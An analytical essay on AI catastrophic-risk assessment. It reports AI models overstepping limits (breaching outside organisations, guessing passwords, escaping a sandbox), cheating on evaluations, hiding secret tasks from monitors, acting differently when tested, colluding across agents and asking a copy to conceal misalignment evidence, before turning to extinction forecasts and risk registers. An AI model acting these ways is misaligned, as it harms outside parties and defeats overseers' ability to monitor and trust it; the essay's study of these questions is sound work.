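Anthropic's broadest behavioural test is an automated audit, in which AI systems put a model through many simulated situations and score its behaviour. Opus 5 did better on it than any earlier Claude model. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they are little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters, because a model that behaves well in 9,999 situations and disastrously in one will still have an excellent average.

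Anthropic also tests whether a model could hide misconduct. In LinuxArena, the model tries to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it acted without reasoning at length first, and in 13.9% when it reasoned at length. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings, but against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining current oversight.

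It is reasonable to compare each model with the monitor it will actually face. But one of the two rates was almost 50% higher than before, and a comparison with an earlier model cannot show whether the original 15% was low enough.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. When Mythos 5 acted recklessly to achieve a user's goal, Anthropic's study of its internal activity indicated that it was aware the action was a transgression, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. Internal activity may be harder for a model to disguise than words, but researchers still have to infer what that activity means.

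Records of real use show how models behave outside artificial tests. Anthropic's monitors caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety filters and network restrictions, and occasionally trying to get into a service without permission. An early version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. How reassuring that rate is depends on the number of outputs. Among 50 million, a rate of 0.01% would mean 5,000 cases, and the monitors may have missed others.

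Faults in training can make all this evidence less reliable. According to Mowshowitz, the faults that Anthropic disclosed in August include exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure, training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and running unrestricted agents without monitoring. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. METR (2026) praises OpenAI for not training its models this way. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its faults, but readers should give its models' written reasoning less weight because of them.

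### How the evidence becomes a rating

Anthropic first tried this kind of assessment in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the models the company had deployed by that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR and a separate team at Anthropic reviewed the report. Anthropic let METR read the passages withheld from the public and asked whether withholding them was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

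Anthropic's staff set out a series of claims, support each with evidence and judge the result as a whole, without a formula for turning the evidence into a rating. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the claims concern what to expect based on experience with earlier models, what the alignment tests found, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview adds more about training and about specific abilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people cannot read.

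Later assessments have relied heavily on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" for Opus 5 because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, showed no more worrying behaviour and was no better at concealment than Mythos Preview. This approach avoids repeating months of work for every release, but small increases in risk can add up. No existing test would detect a 10% increase in risk from one model to the next, yet seven such increases in a row would almost double the risk.

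The ratings are also imprecise. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low", then used the same words for Mythos Preview while saying that the risk had risen. In June 2026 the summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The company corrected the slip in the summary on 25 June. Neither term came with a probability, so readers could not have worked out from the evidence which was right.

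### Why the rating rose in August

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to "low", and in September it gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating. It said it had become less certain because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". On 30 July the company had disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

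Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating. But raising a rating can be right even when the most likely figure has not changed. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in an argument that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and thinks the chance is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The average is about 1 in 900. If the incidents raise the chance that the argument is wrong to 20%, the average rises to about 1 in 480.

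The incidents also made the rating of Opus 5 less certain, although that model had no part in them and nobody had discovered anything new about it. Anthropic had rated Opus 5 "very low" on 24 July, six days before the disclosure, largely by comparing it with Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5. Doubts about the rating of Mythos 5 therefore applied to the rating of Opus 5 as well.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite the higher rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release a stronger internal model but was not broadly slowing development.

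Outsiders had only a limited part in the September rating. METR spent ten working days testing Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, not its alignment, and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated this as low severity. For Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had contributed tests to the alignment assessment itself. Such tests help, but a tester who supplies one piece of evidence has not endorsed the overall rating. METR was in a position to do so in the case of the 2025 report, which it had read in full.

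### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the model would behave similarly in real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

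The researchers also measured evaluation awareness, which rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test than when they did not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

Whether 20% is a serious problem depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a misaligned model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other situations. The table shows its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving.

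| Tests recognised | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1.7% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 100 | 100% |

The assessors would almost certainly still catch the model if it recognised a random 20 of the tests, but recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests that give a model the chance to do something drastic may be the easiest to recognise, because such chances are rare in ordinary work. A model could recognise all of those tests and none of the routine ones, and the average recognition rate would still be only 20%.

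The measured rate may also be too low. Researchers usually detect awareness by reading what the model writes while it reasons, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness.

Anthropic used real code and real sandboxes to make its tests of Opus 5 harder to recognise. It based some tests on actual work sessions that would have given a model a good opportunity to undermine the company. It still found that the model was more aware of being tested than it wanted, though less so than some other recent models, and thought this was unlikely to have significantly affected its conclusions. Realistic tests are the best available answer to this problem, but they can be dangerous. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests.

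### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also invalidate a test by cheating. METR measures ability with a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model would complete half the time. It calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three scoring rules.

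| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating affects a model's measured horizon so much. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its horizon is below 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, it succeeds in three of six and its horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is above 16 hours.

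Cheating should count as failure when the aim is to measure how much honest work a model can do. When the aim is to assess danger, this may give too low a figure, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success can make the figure too high, because finding a flaw in a test may be much easier than doing the task. Excluding the cases works only if they resemble the rest, and for Sol it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

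METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied more on the developer's evidence than on METR's own measurement.

METR also drew some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This makes sense, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret, since a fall in visible misconduct could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding. To tell which, assessors need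 a separate measure of how well the monitors detect misconduct.

### The Hugging Face incident

About two weeks after METR published these results, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

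The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR had come closest to anticipating this in its June assessment. It had found a model that attacked the scoring of its tests, and OpenAI had told it of cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. These behaviors foreshadowed the probable motive for the attack and the cooperation between agents, but METR had not predicted that hundreds of agents would act together or attack another company.

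The incident also weakens METR's reassurance about monitoring. Nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, and the victim disclosed the attack first. A safeguard that depends on stopping a model in time needs to work much faster. However, OpenAI did eventually identify the agents, and METR had been writing about detecting dangerous tendencies, not about how quickly the company would notice an attack.

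In its assessment of its own model Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported a similar "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks" and, in rare cases with earlier versions, active attempts to hide such actions. It did not think that this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the idea that a model whose only goal is to finish its task will do little damage. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong, since it involved another company's models and was not a global catastrophe. But after the incident, Anthropic became less confident that severe misalignment would arise only through deliberate training.

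None of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists closely matches an attack on an outside company to learn how a test is scored. The August report argues that the list is sufficient, mainly because Anthropic has thought carefully and found no other plausible routes. The assessment still needs Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, for scenarios not on the list. Nobody can put a tight limit on the probability of that category, because the record of AI agents at work is so short.

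### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, a misalignment assessment led OpenAI to drop the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things its instructions did not permit.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its decision to hold it back is some evidence that test results can affect what the company does. The tests also measured whether the model exceeds its authority, which is directly relevant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their task. An agent that often exceeds its authority is unsafe to release whatever the reason, so OpenAI did not have to settle whether the model had hidden aims.

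However, cancelling a release does not remove the risk inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. An assessment just before release comes too late to prevent this kind of accident.

### Safety cases before training continues

Also in September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier training. It had just paused training of its own latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

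Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI development, including training and fine-tuning, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether a safety case succeeds.

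A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release, because the finished model does not exist yet and nobody can test it. The developer has to predict its abilities from earlier models and from versions saved during training. Since those predictions may be wrong, the case also has to show that:

- the training environment would contain the model even if it were misaligned;
- monitors would notice an escape or an attack soon enough to matter;
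- staff could stop the run, and would do so at a point they had fixed in advance.

The Hugging Face incident shows how a safety case could add testable claims to a rating such as "very low", which nobody can test directly. A safety case for that evaluation would have had to claim that the agents could not communicate freely, that they could not attack outside systems, and that OpenAI would quickly notice if they did. All three claims would have been false. OpenAI might have believed them anyway, but an engineer could have tested the first two beforehand by trying to send a message between agents and to reach an outside computer.

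With enough access, an outside reviewer could check such claims about equipment, but monitoring is harder to check. A reviewer could plant 100 examples of misconduct in the records and count how many the monitor caught. If it caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. The rate could be higher still for a model trying to hide its misconduct, because the planted examples might be easier to spot. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

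Reviewers also need the freedom to publish an unfavourable conclusion. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

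A rule requiring safety cases would also have to state who decides whether a case is good enough, and whether training stops if it is not. Congress left the equivalent questions open when it ordered reviews of the Kansas laboratory.

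## Extinction forecasts and national risk registers

Anthropic's ratings cover only its own models and give no probabilities. A government deciding how much to spend on reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs a common scale to compare them. Philosophers and forecasters have proposed using the probability that each will cause a global disaster by a given year. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

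### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's figures are overall judgements, so a critic has no particular step to dispute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides his estimate into steps. He estimates the probability that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help those plans.

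| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
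| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% partly because he expected testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone used them. He was also cautious about premise 5, because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, might act in time to prevent worse.

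He called the total "unstable". Using low values for every premise gave him about 1%, and using high values gave him about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by just 15% or so of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, would double the product. His note gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which probabilities he had changed.

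### Whether more steps lower the answer

Some critics think that splitting a claim into many premises makes the estimate too low, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If six premises each deserve 95%, the product is 74%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any premise will report at most 26%.

Carlsmith tested this by reducing his argument to three premises, which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would have been to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one. He also pointed out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. There is no single correct way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for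 Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground but includes a separate condition that AI systems know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

The premises depend on one another, and Carlsmith treats them that way. He says that accepting premises 2 and 3 raises his probability for premise 4 "a lot". But a forecaster may estimate a later premise without fully imagining the world the earlier ones describe. By premise 5, AI developers have failed to solve the problem, and companies have still released the systems despite earlier warnings. If the right figure for premise 5 in such a world is 60% rather than 40%, the overall probability rises from 5.1% to 7.7%.

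The total also omits catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, for instance because someone releases a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for these. He also thought the total might be too high, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

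### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted threats to humanity. Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams that debated the answers and wrote a joint summary. FRI offered prizes for persuasive reasoning.

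The forecasting tournament could not pay people for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted other people's views most accurately scored highest. This method gives people a reason to make an effort, but a group can agree and still be wrong.

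The table gives median forecasts for 2100, taken from Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts are specialists in the hazard being forecast. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
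|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The superforecasters and the specialists disagreed about different things for AI and for engineered pathogens. Dividing the extinction figures for AI by the catastrophe figures gives a rough chance, 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists, that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. For engineered pathogens, the same division gives about 1% and 33%, so they disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. They were closer still, at 4% and 10.25%, on whether such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

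The pathogen figures are much weaker evidence than the AI ones. FRI feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas, so it asked about catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion. Fourteen biology specialists answered the first survey and seven answered the second. The hundredfold gap therefore depends on the median of seven people's answers, and FRI did not claim that these people were representative of their field.

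Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The specialists' median forecast was that there would be no biological weapons events killing 100,000 or more people before 2050, yet they gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance. They may have thought that nearly all the danger comes after 2050, or they may have been considering routes to extinction that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Williams suggests another explanation, that they may not have connected the two answers.

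### Why neither side moved

After four months of argument, the groups disagreed about as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, in a setting where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

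In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants gave a more ordinary explanation for the lack of agreement. They had debated in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader calculated that about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that four months of this kind of discussion did not produce agreement, though better discussion might have done more.

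About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect a difference between people inside and outside that movement.

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI systems able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among respondents, this raised the median forecast for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI specialists. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell only from nine to six, so most of their disagreement about AI remained when both assumed that the technology would arrive. They differed less about Carlsmith's premise 1 than about his later premises.

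Forecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters scored better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

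The wording of a question can affect estimates more than any of these differences. In a separate FRI survey of the public, people gave risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller for people used to probabilities, which is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups on AI.

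### What the short-term questions revealed

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, partly to find out whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, though the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

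Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology.

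The specialists did better on the AI questions, but those questions were mainly about how fast the technology develops, which accounts for only a small part of the disagreement about extinction. FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a government cannot use these scores to choose between extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

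The organisers had reason to expect this. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts in a field where feedback is so slow.

### Figures that lose their assumptions

Once a figure is in print, others can repeat it without the conditions attached to it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates when better ones existed. Several sources cited a 2006 working paper for an estimate of extinction risk based on the apparent absence of intelligent life elsewhere. Its author never published it, and the reviewers could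 not find a copy online. One estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is popular among people who study existential risk, although many volcanologists think it is too pessimistic.

Hadshar's careful account of the tournament compares its results with earlier estimates, some of which define the risk differently. Its table lists Carlsmith's 5% beside the forecasts of extinction, but his figure is for the permanent loss of human control, which some or all people might survive. He had also already raised that estimate to above 10%. The table lists the 14% from his first four premises beside forecasts that a tenth of humanity will die, but premise 4 requires only $1 trillion of damage. Footnotes explain how the 14% was calculated and warn that definitions differ, but someone who copies the table into a briefing may omit the footnotes.

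Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics appears in the same kind of comparison. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) searched Ord's chapter for the argument behind it. He found a history of laboratory escapes, an account of the Soviet weapons programme and a warning that more people will soon be able to engineer pathogens, none of which leads to 1 in 30. Thorstad adds that Ord left out how far the Soviet programme fell short of its military aims. He thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is no better supported, because the fossil record Ord relies on shows that the risk has been low but does not supply a figure.

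Thorstad is right that a reader cannot reconstruct either number, but the same is true of his own suggestion that such risks could be as low as 1 in 10²⁰. A figure that low would need an extremely reliable argument, as Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory did. A commenter also objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe, because the relevant comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. Thorstad's criticism removes a reason to believe the 1 in 30 estimate, but it does not support a much smaller one.

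### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

Extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past events that a forecaster could count. Insurers, by contrast, can count past car accidents. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely people are to lose control of an AI system.

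A forecaster with a reliable theory could manage with fewer past events. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to roughly estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop.

The remaining basis for an extinction estimate is the judgement of forecasters with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about and report it exactly, except that one reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster had scored better.

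This result depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, most of them about fairly common events. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%. The accurate forecaster then gains 0.0025 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the number of questions needed is

(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

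A large tournament could include that many questions, so exaggeration of rare risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But their point about reference classes still holds, because the test would use events such as coups and dam failures, and someone who judges those risks well may still judge AI risk badly.

They also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the high end of their range, because a forecaster who gives a rare event zero probability suffers an unlimited penalty if it happens. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say that the rules reward reporting the average of the range. That average may be well above the figure the forecaster thinks most likely, but it is the right one for calculating expected harm.

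Narayanan and Kapoor's most persuasive argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "forecasters feel that the risk is 3%" is a weak one. This objection is strongest for burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download, and much weaker for research or monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that would be worthwhile across a range of possible risk levels.

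### Replies from those who want estimates

Beard and colleagues answer that someone has to decide which hazards to work on first and weigh technologies that reduce one risk but raise another. Both tasks require some estimate of how large each risk is, even a poor one. For these estimates, they prefer structured expert elicitation to single authors' guesses. Carlsmith similarly argues that people who act on the future are already betting on what will happen, and that a stated number is easier to dispute than a phrase like "significant risk".

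A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that they say nobody can estimate the risk, yet also say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If ignorance rules out confident estimates of the danger, it should also rule out confidence about how a policy would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay, but the reader was right that it needs as much support as a high estimate of the risk would.

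A better estimate of the probability would help with some decisions but not others. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by 1% of its current level, and that 8 billion people are alive.

| Current risk of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists) | 2.4 million | About $4,200 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | About $33,000 |
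| 1 in a million | 80 | $125 million |

American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars for each death prevented. By that standard, the programme would be poor value if the risk were one in a million, but it is good value on either group's estimate in the tournament, so the disagreement between the groups would not affect the decision. The participants seem to have reasoned similarly. Both groups gave the largest share to AI when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

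The assumed reduction of a hundredth matters as much as the probabilities, and the evidence for it is no better. Another of the essay's readers gave a reason why such evidence would be hard to find. For asteroids, analysts can estimate the risk if nobody does anything and then subtract the effect of a defence. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities only because they assume different amounts of future safety work.

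### Britain's reasonable worst case

National governments usually avoid the question of extinction. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment that ministers and emergency services use for planning. For each hazard, officials describe a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible version of the event that leaves out highly unlikely extremes. They score this scenario from one to five for likelihood and impact, and plot it on a grid.

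The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register gave a pandemic the highest impact score and a likelihood of between 5% and 25% over five years. In its scenario, half the population falls ill. Of those, 4% need hospital treatment and 2.5% die, which comes to about 840,000 deaths. Hospital planners can use these figures to work out how many beds and how much mortuary space to prepare, which they could not do with a probability of extinction.

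The same edition listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops over a long period and makes other problems worse. Chronic risks did not go on the grid, so AI received neither a likelihood nor an impact score. Putting AI on the grid would not have separated the superforecasters' extinction forecast from the specialists', because both would fall in the same square. If the tournament's forecasts for AI are spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of extinction in any five years is about 0.02% according to the superforecasters and just under 0.2% according to the specialists. Both figures are in the register's lowest likelihood band, which covers everything below 0.2%, and extinction would be in its highest impact band, which has no upper limit.

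Planning for one severe scenario can also leave a government unprepared for others. In July 2024 the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning concentrated on influenza. The inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which covers disasters of every size, would address part of this criticism.

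### The assessment Congress asked for

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where these were feasible and credible. RAND carried out the assessment and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. The report covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

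RAND treated natural and engineered pandemics together, and could draw on the record of past outbreaks for the natural ones. It gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, but described ways AI might do so, including by making war, pandemics and other hazards worse, and said how uncertain the evidence was. The act's qualification about credible estimates allowed for this omission. Without that probability, however, officials cannot use the assessment to divide a budget between AI and pandemics, which was the original reason for wanting a common scale.

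The act ties the assessment to emergency planning by requiring DHS to add to federal response plans a strategy for protecting civilians and meeting their basic needs after a catastrophe. The missing probability matters less for this purpose, because planners need to know what would break down, such as food supplies or electricity, more than how often.

### Extinction probabilities in official hands

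Officials have occasionally used such estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and described this as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the remark bewildered experts, and they cite it as evidence that people interpret the same figure very differently. Khan made the comment in passing and did not base any commission decision on it.

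A 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI came closer to official use. Gladstone had asked staff at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone acknowledged that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but this is only slight evidence against the forecasts, because even the highest implied an 80% chance of no incident.

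A House of Lords committee in Britain gave its estimates in words rather than numbers. Its February 2024 report on large language models concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within ten. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean about 80% to 90%. If the committee used the phrase in that sense, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential threat within a decade, far higher than the tournament's AI specialists estimated for the rest of the century. The committee probably meant to reassure readers, and a number would have shown them how low it thought the risk was.

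## Laws that require AI risk assessments

Governments compile risk registers for their own planning. Since 2023, lawmakers have also begun to require AI developers to assess the risks of their models. A law that requires such an uncertain assessment has to settle who must make it, how much risk is acceptable, who checks the work and what happens if it is poor. Lawmakers have used exact numbers to decide which developers must make an assessment, but have mostly let the developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

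### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

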